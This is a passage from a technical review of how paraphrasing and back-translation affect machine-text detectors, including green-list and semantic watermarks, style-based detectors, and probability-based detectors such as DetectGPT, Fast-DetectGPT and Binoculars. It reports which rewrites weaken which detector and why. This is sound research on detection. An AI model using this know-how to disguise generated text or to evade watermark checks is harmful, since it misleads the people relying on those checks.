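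### The same rewriting cannot add a difference

TV is still useful for reasoning about paraphrasing because it behaves differently in one-sided and two-sided evaluations. Suppose there are only two texts, A and B. People write A 80% of the time and B 20%, while a machine writes A 30% and B 70%, so TV is 0.5. A paraphraser turns A into text C 90% of the time and into text D otherwise. It turns B into C 40% of the time and into D otherwise. When both human and machine text are paraphrased, the human text becomes C 80% of the time and the machine text 55%, so TV halves to 0.25.

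For any detector and threshold, let k(x) be the probability that the paraphraser turns text x into something the detector flags. The flag rate for paraphrased machine text minus the flag rate for paraphrased human text is the sum, over all texts x, of (M(x) − H(x)) × k(x), where M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that a machine and a person write x. Since k(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when k(x) is 1 wherever M(x) exceeds H(x) and 0 elsewhere. That maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between the original machine and human texts, so no detector can have a larger gap in flag rates on the paraphrases.

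Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) reviews how much the distance shrinks. By a classical result, the TV after paraphrasing is at most the original TV times a factor, which is the largest TV between the output distributions of any two inputs. In the two-text world, the outputs of A and B have a TV of 0.5, so the distance halves. Real paraphrasers keep the topic, so an essay on bridges and an essay on whales never produce the same output. The factor is then 1, so the result doesn't guarantee any shrinkage, though the distance still cannot grow.

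A lower cap alone does not prove that the best achievable AUROC falls, because the best detector may sit below the cap. A second argument shows that the best achievable AUROC cannot rise. Paraphrasing a text and then scoring the result is one way of scoring the original. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) states the general principle that if a single random process turns the first set of signals into the second, any decision rule for the second can be reproduced on the first. The likelihood-ratio detector on the originals has the highest possible TPR at every FPR, so it does at least as well as any paraphrase-then-score method. A two-sided gain can therefore come only from a detector that was not optimal on the original texts.

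Real detectors are not optimal, so paraphrasing both human and AI text can still raise AUROC. For example, a detector might misread unusual formatting in human text, and a paraphraser that strips the formatting from both classes would help it. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that adding noise to a channel's output never improves the channel, but adding noise to its input may. A paraphraser does both, because the writer's output is the detector's input. In practice, such gains seem to be small. The largest rise that Shill and Nandi measured on RAID when both classes were changed was from 0.76 to 0.80, for Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL after extra paragraph breaks, and it was not significant.

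The argument holds only if the paraphraser treats a text the same way whether a human or a model wrote it. It fails if you use different prompts or settings for the two classes, or if you discard failed paraphrases but keep their originals.

One-sided evaluation has no such limit. In the two-text world, if we paraphrase only the machine texts, people still write A and B, but every machine text becomes C or D. TV rises from 0.5 to 1, and a detector that recognises C and D makes no mistakes. Even if the machine had copied human writing perfectly, so that TV started at 0, its paraphrases would be just as easy to spot. A paraphraser may instead bring machine text closer to human text, which makes one-sided detection harder. Sadasivan and colleagues derive that case from their limit, but the limit doesn't guarantee that a paraphraser will reduce the distance.

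### An experiment that paraphrased every text first

An experiment by Shill and Nandi fits the theory closely. Because DIPPER seemed to make text look more machine-like, they tested whether paraphrasing every incoming text and scoring the paraphrases could protect a detector. They took 100 human and 100 machine texts from RAID, made five paraphrases of each, and scored them with Fast-DetectGPT.

| | Original texts | Paraphrases |
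|---|---|---|
| Mean machine score | 4.56 | −0.50 |
| Mean human score | −0.24 | −1.68 |
| Gap between the means | 4.80 | 1.18 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The defence made detection worse, including on machine texts that had already been through a paraphrase attack. On those texts, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.77, and a plain log-likelihood detector's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.63. Normalised scores fell by 1.05 for machine text and 0.30 for human text, leaving a quarter of the original gap between them.

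AUROC fell less than it would have from the smaller gap alone. Under the bell-curve formula, an AUROC of 0.95 with a gap of 4.80 implies a combined spread (the square root in the formula) of about 2.9. With that same spread, a gap of 1.18 would give an AUROC of only 0.66. The measured 0.81 implies a spread of about 1.3, so the scores also became less spread out. If Shill and Nandi averaged the five paraphrases' scores, that would explain part of the drop in spread.

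The direction in which the human scores moved is harder to explain. In the paper's main test, DIPPER pushed human text towards the machine end, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged between 7% and 20% of the paraphrased human texts, depending on the scoring model, against 1% of the originals. In the defence experiment, human scores went down. Machine scores fell so far that paraphrased machine text scored below unaltered human text on average, whereas in the main test it had scored well above it. Shill and Nandi's list of contributions describes the defence as built on DIPPER paraphrasing, but they give no DIPPER settings for the experiment itself. Different settings from the main test might explain the opposite shifts. The starting AUROC of 0.95 is higher than Fast-DetectGPT reached on the full RAID sample with any scoring model (0.73 to 0.85), so the 100 machine texts were probably an easier mix to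 detect.

We would expect this loss of separation from the same-rewriting argument, whatever the settings. But because the fall in human scores is unexplained, the experiment is weak evidence about DIPPER's signature. It also undercuts the idea that paraphrasing in general makes text look more machine-like.

Shill and Nandi contrast their result with a 2025 method from Rivera Soto and colleagues, who trained a model to undo paraphrasing and raised AUROC by 22%. The two findings are compatible. A detector in use would have to run such a model on every incoming text, so the model cannot add information about who wrote the text, but it can turn the text back into a form that the detector classifies more accurately.

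### Ceilings and floors

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a detector that starts at 0.96 can gain at most 0.04, while one that starts at 0.72 can gain up to 0.28. The same change in the gap between the mean human and AI scores also moves AUROC less when AUROC is already near 1. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with variance 1, widening the gap from 1 to 2 raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.92, but widening it from 4 to 5 raises AUROC by only 0.002.

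Comparing AUROC gains across datasets can mislead when the starting AUROCs differ. After DIPPER paraphrasing, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL rose from 0.76 to 0.91 on RAID and from 0.88 to 0.93 on DetectRL. The gain on RAID is about three times as large, but the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by about 61% on RAID and 42% on DetectRL, a much smaller difference.

An AUROC near its maximum can also hide a loss of separation. If the gap shrinks from 5 to 4, the detector has lost a fifth of its separation, but AUROC barely moves. The detector may look robust only because it started with a large gap, and a second, stronger paraphrase could then make AUROC fall suddenly. TPR at 1% FPR usually shows the loss earlier, because it depends on the machine texts nearest the threshold.

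Paraphrasing cannot lower a TPR that is already 0%. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased text from Llama-2-13B with a smaller Llama-2 model. After one round, the likelihood detector's TPR at 1% FPR fell from 99.2% to 65.2%, while the entropy detector's rose from 0% to 10.4%.

One remedy is to convert each AUROC into the gap between mean scores that would produce it if both variances were 1. This gap is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUROC of 0.76 becomes a gap of 1.0, and 0.98 becomes 2.9. The conversion is unreliable close to 1, where a few misordered pairs determine the result. If a detector already has an AUROC of 1, comparing the raw score shifts or testing on harder generators works better.

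Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the mix of easy and hard texts alone can determine whether paraphrasing raises or lowers it. In the constructed example, the easy texts start at an AUROC of 1.00 and can only fall, while the hard texts start at 0.36 and have room to rise. AUROC goes up when a quarter of the machine texts are hard, but the same paraphraser would lower it for the same detector if fewer than about 4% were hard.

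## Detectors whose signal is known: watermarks, style and meaning

Comparing scores before and after paraphrasing shows how far each class's scores moved, but not which feature of the text caused the change. For most detectors, nobody knows that feature for certain. Watermark detectors are an exception because their designers put the signal into the text. A few other detectors measure one property their designers chose, such as similarity in style or the choice of verbs. With both kinds, researchers can test the claim that paraphrasing disrupts surface signals but not abstract ones.

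### Counting favoured tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-list watermark that later papers call KGW. At each position, a secret function turns the previous token into the seed of a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list. The software then adds a constant δ to the language model's scores for green tokens. The detector has the same function, so it can rebuild the green list at every position.

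If a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the detector score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text contains than expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count under chance. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, a 36-token text with γ = 0.25 would contain about 9 green tokens by chance, but the watermarked text contained 28. Its z is above 7, which would occur by chance less than once in a trillion texts.

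Replacing one token removes the watermark signal from two. The new token is green only by chance, and so is the next one, because its green list depended on the token that was replaced. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted an average of 159.5 green tokens in 200, compared with 100 expected by chance, so z is about 8.4. If a paraphraser replaces 60% of the tokens at random, a token and its predecessor both survive in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. This cuts the excess from 59.5 tokens to 9.5 and z to 1.3. By the bell-curve formula, AUROC falls from almost 1 to about 0.83. Because z grows with the square root of the length, a long enough text can still be detected after paraphrasing. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same rewriting would leave z at 3.0 and AUROC at 0.98.

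A paraphraser's own habits often complicate AUROC results, but they should not raise z under KGW because the paraphraser has no access to the secret lists. Paraphrased human text should therefore score like any other human text, and a fall in AUROC means a loss of watermark signal.

Saito and colleagues had two models answer questions with a watermark switched on. They rewrote the answers with DIPPER, at 60 for both word changes and reordering, and compared them with unaltered human answers. These are the AUROCs, multiplied by 100:

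| Watermark | Llama-3, original | Llama-3, after DIPPER | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, after DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.6 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 59.2 |
| Unigram | 93.1 | 32.3 | 91.1 | 59.8 |
| K-SemStamp | 96.2 | 60.6 | 98.6 | 60.7 |

KGW fell further than the rough calculation predicts, perhaps because DIPPER also reorders the text. Two other token watermarks in the same test, SynthID and EXP-Gumbel, dropped to between 55 and 66.

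The result for Unigram is stranger, and Llama-3's watermarked answers scored below the human answers in about two thirds of pairs after DIPPER. Unigram is KGW with a single green list for the whole text, which *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes as KGW with no preceding context. Replacing a token therefore doesn't weaken its neighbour's signal. In the calculation above, 40% of the tokens would keep their signal and AUROC would stay at 0.99. *SimMark* (Dabiriaghdam and Wang, 2025) also notes that Unigram's developers proved it more robust to editing than KGW.

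Losing the watermark signal can lower AUROC only to 50, so something else must have pushed it below that. Saito and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the most likely cause is Unigram's fixed list. Under KGW, a common word such as "the" is green in some places and red in others, so its effects on the score tend to cancel out. Under Unigram, it is always green or always red. If the words DIPPER prefers are mostly red, its paraphrases will score below human text. A paraphraser's word preferences can therefore affect Unigram's scores, but they should not affect KGW's. Llama-3 and Qwen3 have different vocabularies and hence different lists, which would explain why Unigram stayed above 50 on Qwen3. Repeating the experiment with several secret keys would test this explanation, because the bias should change direction from key to key.

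### Steering sentences into regions of meaning

If rewording destroys token watermarks, one remedy is to watermark the meaning instead. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *k-SemStamp* with an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors and places those with similar meanings close together. They embedded the sentences of 8,000 paragraphs and grouped the vectors into eight regions. During generation, a fixed pseudorandom rule uses the previous sentence's region to select two of the eight regions as valid for the next sentence. The generator writes candidate sentences until one lands in a valid region, at a safe margin from the boundary. On book summaries, this took an average of 13.3 candidates per sentence.

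The detector splits a text into sentences, counts those in valid regions and computes the same z as KGW, with γ = 0.25. A text of ten sentences, all in valid regions, has a z of 5.5. To keep a paraphrased sentence in its region, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to an unrelated sentence, as in an earlier version, *SemStamp* (2023).

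The K-SemStamp paper's own tests support the idea that meaning survives paraphrasing. Three paraphrasers each rewrote watermarked news text one sentence at a time. K-SemStamp's AUROC fell from 99.6 to 99.5, 97.8 and 90.8, depending on the paraphraser, while KGW's fell from 99.6 to 95.9, 88.5 and 82.8. In Saito and colleagues' test, however, K-SemStamp ended up below KGW on Llama-3's answers, news summaries and essays.

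Rewriting one sentence at a time preserves the number and order of the sentences, and K-SemStamp depends on both. For example, in a text of four watermarked sentences A, B, C and D, the watermark consists of three links, from A to B, B to C and C to D. If a paraphraser swaps B and C, the links become A to C, C to B and B to D. All three are new, and each is valid only by chance, although every sentence keeps its meaning.

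Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, found that paraphrasers routinely disturb these links. When GPT-3.5 rewrote 500 passages, most ended up with a different number of sentences because the model had split or merged some. A merged sentence may fall in a different region, which also spoils the test for the next sentence. The older SemStamp, which links its sentences in the same way, caught 91% of watermarked texts at a 5% false positive rate before GPT-3.5 rewrote them and 22% afterwards. When Hou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each sentence separately, SemStamp's detection rate on news text fell from 97% to 53%. The two experiments differ in other ways, so sentence structure may not explain the whole difference in results. *SAMark* (2026) also attributes the weakness of these watermarks to their dependence on sentence order.

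A domain mismatch may also have hurt K-SemStamp. Its regions are fitted to one kind of text, and Saito and colleagues used a software toolkit's default configuration for all three of their tasks. When Hou and colleagues tested K-SemStamp on book summaries after one paraphraser, its TPR at 1% FPR was 66% for a version fitted to news and 86% for a version fitted to book summaries. Saito and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate how well K-SemStamp performs when it is well fitted. They still show that a signal in sentence meaning can be as fragile as one in tokens if detection depends on the order of the sentences.

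The SIR watermark chooses which tokens to favour based on the meaning of the preceding text, and a paraphrase should preserve that meaning. But SIR still marks individual tokens, and Schäfer and colleagues point out that in most schemes of this type, swapping a token for a synonym is likely to remove its signal. In Hou and colleagues' tests on news, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 lowered SIR's AUROC from 99.9 to 80.2, slightly below KGW's.

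### Style and meaning with the same 100 examples

Style-based detectors need no cooperation from the generator's developer. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) measured how paraphrasing affects StyleDetect, their 2024 style-based detector. StyleDetect represents texts as vectors, and texts by the same author get similar vectors. It embeds 100 example texts from the generator and scores a new text by the cosine similarity between its vector and those of the examples. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

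The 100 examples are unparaphrased outputs of the original generator. They give StyleDetect information that token-probability detectors don't have, so comparing it only with those detectors would be unfair. Rivera Soto and colleagues included the examples to test whether a rewritten text still resembles what the generator normally writes. As a control, they built SemDetect, which receives the same 100 examples but embeds them by meaning instead of style. If the examples alone explained StyleDetect's strong performance, SemDetect would perform well too.

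They tested both on Reddit comments by Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, before and after paraphrasing (AUROC × 100):

| Detector | Original | After DIPPER | After GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDetect | 98 | 89 | 99 |
| SemDetect | 73 | 72 | 75 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which received no examples, rose after DIPPER and fell after GPT-4o-mini.

SemDetect loses only one point of AUROC under DIPPER, while StyleDetect loses nine, but StyleDetect is still the better detector after paraphrasing. If we convert each AUROC into the gap between mean scores, as in the last section, StyleDetect's gap shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7, a loss of 40%, and SemDetect's shrinks by about 5%. However, SemDetect orders 27% of the pairs wrongly before any paraphrasing, while StyleDetect orders only 11% wrongly after DIPPER. SemDetect's AUROC changes little because it measures meaning, which paraphrasing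 preserves. Meaning hardly distinguishes the two classes here, because the machine comments were replies to real Reddit comments and so covered much the same topics as the human ones.

StyleDetect may score 99 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrasing because GPT-4o-mini was also one of the three generators. Its paraphrases could match the examples because they are in its own style, even if the original author's style was lost, so the score doesn't prove that style survives rewriting. In a further test on newer generators, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that examples from Qwen3-8B worked almost as well as Qwen3-14B's own for detecting Qwen3-14B, with an AUROC(1) of 0.91 against 0.92. They concluded that current chat models largely share a style.

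DIPPER learned to paraphrase from translated novels and is not a chat model, so it has less of that style to add. It also edits more heavily than GPT-4o-mini. On Reddit comments it changed an average of 168 characters, compared with 123 for GPT-4o-mini, and its paraphrases were less similar in meaning to the originals (0.76 against 0.90). The score of 89 after DIPPER is therefore the better evidence that some of the generators' style survives. Paraphrasing the human comments with GPT-4o-mini as well would show how much of the score of 99 comes from the paraphraser.

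### Verbs as a stand-in for events

A text's sequence of events seems more abstract than its style, since a paraphrase should report the same events. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector based on event sequences. They approximated each event by its verb, rather than extracting the event itself as a full system would, so a text becomes an ordered list of verbs.

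To see whether the list survives rewriting, they divided the number of verbs the two versions share by the number of distinct verbs across both. If a text has the verbs "reopen", "take" and "trust", and a paraphrase replaces "take" with "use", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. This measure checks only which verbs are present, not their order.

Creanga and Dinu asked Mistral-7B to make machine texts sound more human and more varied, which is a stronger request than a plain paraphrase. The verb overlap between the rewrites and their originals was 0.067. In one example, "analyze" and "discover" became "examine" and "reveal", although the events stayed the same. Some of the loss must come from length, because the rewritten texts contained about 18 verbs and typical machine texts in the data about 50. But the difference in length would still allow an overlap of up to about 0.44 if every verb in a rewrite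 came from its original, so Mistral did replace most of the verbs. The verb list was therefore a surface feature, even if the idea behind it was abstract.

The detector was already weak before paraphrasing, though, so its AUROC had little room to fall. On unaltered text from five sources, its best AUROC was 0.577, on how-to articles, and on the other four it was below chance, down to 0.385 on scientific abstracts. Reversing the scores for the abstracts would give 0.615, higher than for the how-to articles, but no single scoring direction puts all five sources above chance. A detector like this could keep the same AUROC after any amount of paraphrasing, and that would not be evidence of robustness. The experiment also doesn't show that events are a poor signal, since, as Creanga and Dinu acknowledge, a proper event extractor might behave differently. In the same study, a trained RoBERTa classifier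 still flagged 95% of the rewritten texts.

### Peer reviews: word frequencies against embeddings

*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (Kumar, Sahu et al., 2024) gives the most direct comparison of a wording signal with an embedding signal. It tests two detectors for machine-written reviews of scientific papers. The first uses token frequency. For each adjective, it calculates the share of machine reviews and the share of human reviews that contain it. To score a new review, it adds up each set of shares over the review's adjectives and feeds the two totals to a small neural network. The second detector has a GPT model write its own review of the same paper, embeds both reviews and measures their cosine similarity, on the theory that a machine-written review will resemble the GPT model's.

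Kumar and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of flagged reviews that are machine-written with the share of machine-written reviews that the detector flags. After paraphrasing, both detectors lost more than half of it:

| Detector | ICLR, original | ICLR, paraphrased | NeurIPS, original | NeurIPS, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | 99.9 | 43.1 | 99.7 | 49.7 |
| Regeneration and embedding | 96.8 | 42.2 | 93.4 | 40.2 |

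ICLR and NeurIPS are two machine learning conferences. The surface-versus-abstract account predicts the first row but not the second. F1 depends on the network's decision threshold, so part of the loss may come from scores crossing that threshold without much change in the reviews' ranking. If so, AUROC might have fallen less.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the embedding detector failed because it depended on vocabulary as well as meaning. Kumar and colleagues replaced words in each review with synonyms that appeared in the regenerated review, then retrained the detectors on texts modified the same way. The embedding detector's F1 rose to 84.3 on ICLR and 87.2 on NeurIPS, recovering most of the loss, though retraining may account for some of the gain.

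### An abstract signal that held

Targeting an abstract signal doesn't by itself make a detector robust to paraphrasing. K-SemStamp, the verb detector and the regeneration detector all use signals beyond the wording, but rewriting disturbs the measurements they rely on. An abstract signal is useful only if it separates human from machine text and the detector can still measure it after rewriting.

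One detector of commercial web posts seems to meet both conditions. *SlopShape* (2026) compares a model based on structural features with one based on style features and with word-based detectors. On unedited posts, the best word-based detectors had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 100. The structural model scored 97.0, and the style model scored 8.8 points below the structural model. When an attacker reworded the posts, the structural model's accuracy hardly changed.

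The study treats structure and style as different signals because the two models made mostly different mistakes. Of 1,740 test posts, the structural model misclassified 29 and the style model 101, with 9 in common. If the mistakes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 2, so the two signals are partly connected or some posts are hard for both. Rewording mostly preserves a post's structure. A paraphraser that moves, splits and merges sentences, as DIPPER and GPT-3.5 did to text with sentence watermarks, would be a harder test for this detector.

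## Detectors that read token probabilities

Token-probability detectors rely on the tendency of language models to pick words that other language models also rate as likely, so they don't need a watermark. Their formulas are short and public, so one can trace how changing a single word affects the score. This helps explain an odd result on the RAID texts, where paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the AUROC of the simplest token-probability detectors but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars.

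### Log-likelihood and log-rank

A language model processes a text from left to right. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the detector looks up the probability of the token that is actually there. Write p(xⱼ) for the probability of the j-th token given all the tokens before it. For a text x of L tokens,

log-likelihood = (1/L) × Σⱼ log p(xⱼ)

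With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the log-likelihood, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.61. Detectors treat a log-likelihood closer to zero as more machine-like. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood. A perplexity of 5 means the tokens had a typical probability of one in five. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) scored RAID texts with GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, and found an average perplexity of 4.9 for machine text and about 17 for human text.

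Log-rank uses the order of the token probabilities, not their size. At each position, the detector sorts the vocabulary from most to least probable and finds the rank of the actual token, then averages the logarithms of these ranks over the text. Machine text has a low average, so researchers flip the sign so that a higher score indicates machine text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared log-rank with log-likelihood on news articles generated by five open models. Log-rank had an average AUROC of 0.87, and log-likelihood had 0.83.

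Both measures depend on the topic as well as the author. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The open model Falcon gave the answer a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the averages for both machine and human text. Few people write about capybaras and astrophysics together, so any model that isn't given the prompt assigns the words a low probability, and a log-likelihood detector would classify the passage as human. More elaborate detectors correct for this by comparing the text's score with a baseline, but a paraphrase can change the baseline as well as the score.

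### DetectGPT compares a text with small rewrites

DetectGPT's baseline is a set of slightly altered copies of the text. Mitchell and colleagues masked random two-word spans until they had covered 15% of the words, and had T5, a model that fills gaps, supply replacements. They made 100 such copies of each text and computed

d(x) = log p(x) − mean of log p(x̃) over the copies x̃

where log p is now the sum over the whole text. Dividing d by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities typically raised AUROC by another 0.02.

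The formula rests on the hypothesis that a model's own output lies near a local peak of its probability function. Almost any small rewrite of that output would then lower its probability, making d large and positive. A small rewrite of a human text may raise or lower the probability, so d stays near zero. Mitchell and colleagues also interpret d geometrically. If texts were points in a smooth space where neighbours have similar meanings, d would be roughly −½ times the trace of the Hessian of log p, the matrix of its second derivatives. The trace sums the curvature along each axis. At a peak, the surface curves downwards in every direction, so the trace is negative and d is positive.

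Paraphrasing is unusually damaging to DetectGPT because a paraphrase is the same kind of change as the detector's own rewrites. It moves the text off the probability peak, so further rewrites raise the probability about as often as they lower it, and d falls towards its value for human text. This fits the collapse that Sadasivan and colleagues saw after light paraphrasing. The damage grows with the amount of rewriting. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced random five-word spans with T5's output, AUROC stayed above 0.8 even with nearly a quarter of the text replaced.

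### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compare each word with its alternatives

DetectGPT has to run a language model about a hundred times per text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewritten copies with a calculation that needs one run of each model, which cut the time for one test set from 22 hours to 4 minutes. At each position they keep the preceding words fixed and work out what log-probability a token drawn from a language model would have on average. The score is

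d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

μ = Σⱼ Σᵥ q(v) log p(v)

σ² = Σⱼ [Σᵥ q(v) (log p(v))² − μⱼ²]

The inner sums run over every token v in the vocabulary, with probabilities conditioned on the words before position j, and μⱼ is the j-th term of μ. The sampling model q supplies the alternative tokens and the scoring model p scores them. The same model can serve as both q and p. Bao and colleagues found that machine texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0.

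Subtracting the expected log-probability matters because some tokens, such as surnames, are hard to predict whoever is writing. On news articles by ChatGPT, the subtraction reduced the standard deviation of single-token log-probabilities from 2.19 to 1.63. The score then varies less with the subject matter.

Binoculars uses nearly the same ingredients but divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

B(x) = log p(x) / μ

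Hans and colleagues describe this as log perplexity divided by log cross-perplexity. They take p from Falcon-7B-Instruct and q from Falcon-7B, two closely related seven-billion-parameter models. Both log p(x) and μ are negative, so the ratio is positive. It is below 1 when the text's tokens are more probable than the alternatives are on average. A low ratio indicates machine text, so *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of disaster posts, uses −B as the detector score. The capybara passage had a ratio of 0.73, well under Hans and colleagues' threshold of 0.901, because μ, like log p(x), was far from zero.

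With the same pair of models, a text whose log probability equals its expected value scores 0 on Fast-DetectGPT and 1 on Binoculars. The two detectors can still rank other texts differently, partly because Fast-DetectGPT's score grows with length. If every token's log probability exceeds its expected value by the same margin, a text twice as long scores about 1.4 times as high on Fast-DetectGPT, while its Binoculars ratio doesn't change. A paraphraser that lengthens or shortens machine text can therefore change its Fast-DetectGPT score without changing its Binoculars score.

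### One sentence in three versions

In an invented example with one scored word, a language model gives "hot" a probability of 0.6, "salty" 0.3 and "scalding" 0.1 after "The soup was too". The expected log-probability is 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.1 × (−2.30) = −0.90.

Suppose someone replaces "hot" with the rarer "scalding", and a language model then rewrites the sentence as "They left the soup because it was hot". This restores the common word in a new context, where many words could follow "because it was". If "hot" has a probability of 0.5 there and fifty other words have 0.01 each, the expected log-probability is now −2.65.

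| Last word | Probability | Log-likelihood | Expected | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hot", original | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| "scalding", synonym | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.90 | −2.50 | 2.56 |
| "hot", model's rewrite | 0.5 | −0.69 | −2.65 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The synonym makes the text look more human on every measure, and the rewrite undoes that. By raw log-likelihood, the rewritten sentence is slightly less machine-like than the original. By the normalised scores, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, it is more machine-like, because the writer chose the most likely word from a much more spread-out distribution. Log-rank is the same for both sentences because "hot" ranks first in each.

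### Why raw and normalised scores part

When Fast-DetectGPT uses the same model for sampling and scoring, −μ is the total entropy of the text, the uncertainty measure that Sadasivan and colleagues tested as a detector. Bao and colleagues point out that the numerator is therefore the sum of a likelihood score and an entropy score. A paraphrase that introduces less likely words lowers the likelihood score but tends to raise the entropy score, because the next word becomes harder to predict.

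In Bao and colleagues' paraphrase test, a small T5 model reworded ChatGPT's texts one sentence at a time. AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.81 for log-likelihood and from 0.96 to 0.87 for Fast-DetectGPT, but rose from 0.27 to 0.38 for entropy. The entropy detector also improved slightly in Mitchell and colleagues' test as T5 replaced up to 24% of the text. Rising entropy probably explains the gain in Sadasivan and colleagues' test as well, since the detector treats high entropy as a sign of machine text.

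The entropy effect seems to have dominated on the RAID texts. The first four detectors in this table from Shill and Nandi all score with GPT-Neo, so the choice of scoring model cannot explain why their results differ. Lastde treats the sequence of token probabilities as a time series.

| Detector and scoring model | Original AUROC | One-sided, after DIPPER | Two-sided, after DIPPER | Paraphrased human texts flagged |
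|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, GPT-Neo | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Log-rank, GPT-Neo | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.68 | 0% |
| Lastde, GPT-Neo | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 20% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-2 XL | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.66 | 7% |

In the one-sided comparison, Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo beats log-likelihood by 0.22 AUROC after DIPPER. In the two-sided comparison the lead shrinks to 0.06, slightly less than it was before paraphrasing. So normalisation made the detector respond to DIPPER's wording, in human text as much as in machine text, rather than helping it keep detecting the generator's signal. Log-likelihood hardly responds to that wording, and its one-sided and two-sided figures are almost the same.

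Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of the normalised scores on both datasets, but lowered that of the raw scores only on RAID. On the DetectRL texts, DIPPER barely changed the AUROC of log-likelihood and log-rank (0.91 before, 0.92 after), while Lastde rose from 0.90 to 0.94 and Fast-DetectGPT rose with all three scoring models.

### The same detector with a different paraphraser

A gain under DIPPER says little about other paraphrasers. In the Reddit experiment that compared style with meaning, Rivera Soto and colleagues also ran Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars on the same machine-written comments after several kinds of rewriting (AUROC × 100):

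| Rewriting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 79 |
| DIPPER | 81 | 83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to paraphrase | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to imitate a given author | 69 | 74 |
| TinyStyler | 89 | 92 |

TinyStyler is a small model, trained on Reddit, that rewrites text in the style of a chosen author. The original comments and the human comments were the same throughout, so the rewriting must account for the whole range from 59 to 89. The prompt also matters, since GPT-4o-mini lowered Fast-DetectGPT's score by 12 points when it simply paraphrased and by 2 points when it had an author to imitate. The table doesn't rank how well each method hides the generator, because TinyStyler's output was the easiest for these two detectors to catch and the hardest for the style-based detector.

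Back-translation through Chinese had a far larger effect on the DetectRL texts. Log-likelihood's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.25, so the translated machine text looked more human than the human text in three quarters of pairs. Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo fell from 0.90 to 0.46. But when Shill and Nandi translated the human texts too, log-likelihood's AUROC was 0.85, so most of the difference between the classes had survived. The translator had lowered the probability of both human and machine texts, which made its output look human whoever wrote the original. A paraphraser can therefore shift texts towards the machine end, as DIPPER did, or towards the human end, as Google Translate did.

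### Signature, scoring model or generator mix

The paraphraser's signature is the explanation with the most direct support. Paraphrasing both the human and the AI text tests it, and in Shill and Nandi's results the human scores moved as the explanation predicts for both DIPPER and back-translation. Rivera Soto and colleagues, who reported the most quoted reversal, did not paraphrase their human comments, so the fall from 71 to 59 under GPT-4o-mini could come from a loss of the generators' signal, from a paraphraser signature that looks human, or from both.

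Bao and colleagues suggested that their T5 paraphraser lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC because it reworded each sentence in isolation, which made the text less coherent. To check, they swapped two adjacent words in every sentence of more than 20 words. AUROC fell by a similar amount, to 0.86, which they took as confirmation. The test does show that damaged text scores lower, but swapping adjacent words spoils the grammar within a sentence, whereas the paraphraser spoiled the links between sentences. The cause of the original drop is therefore still unclear.

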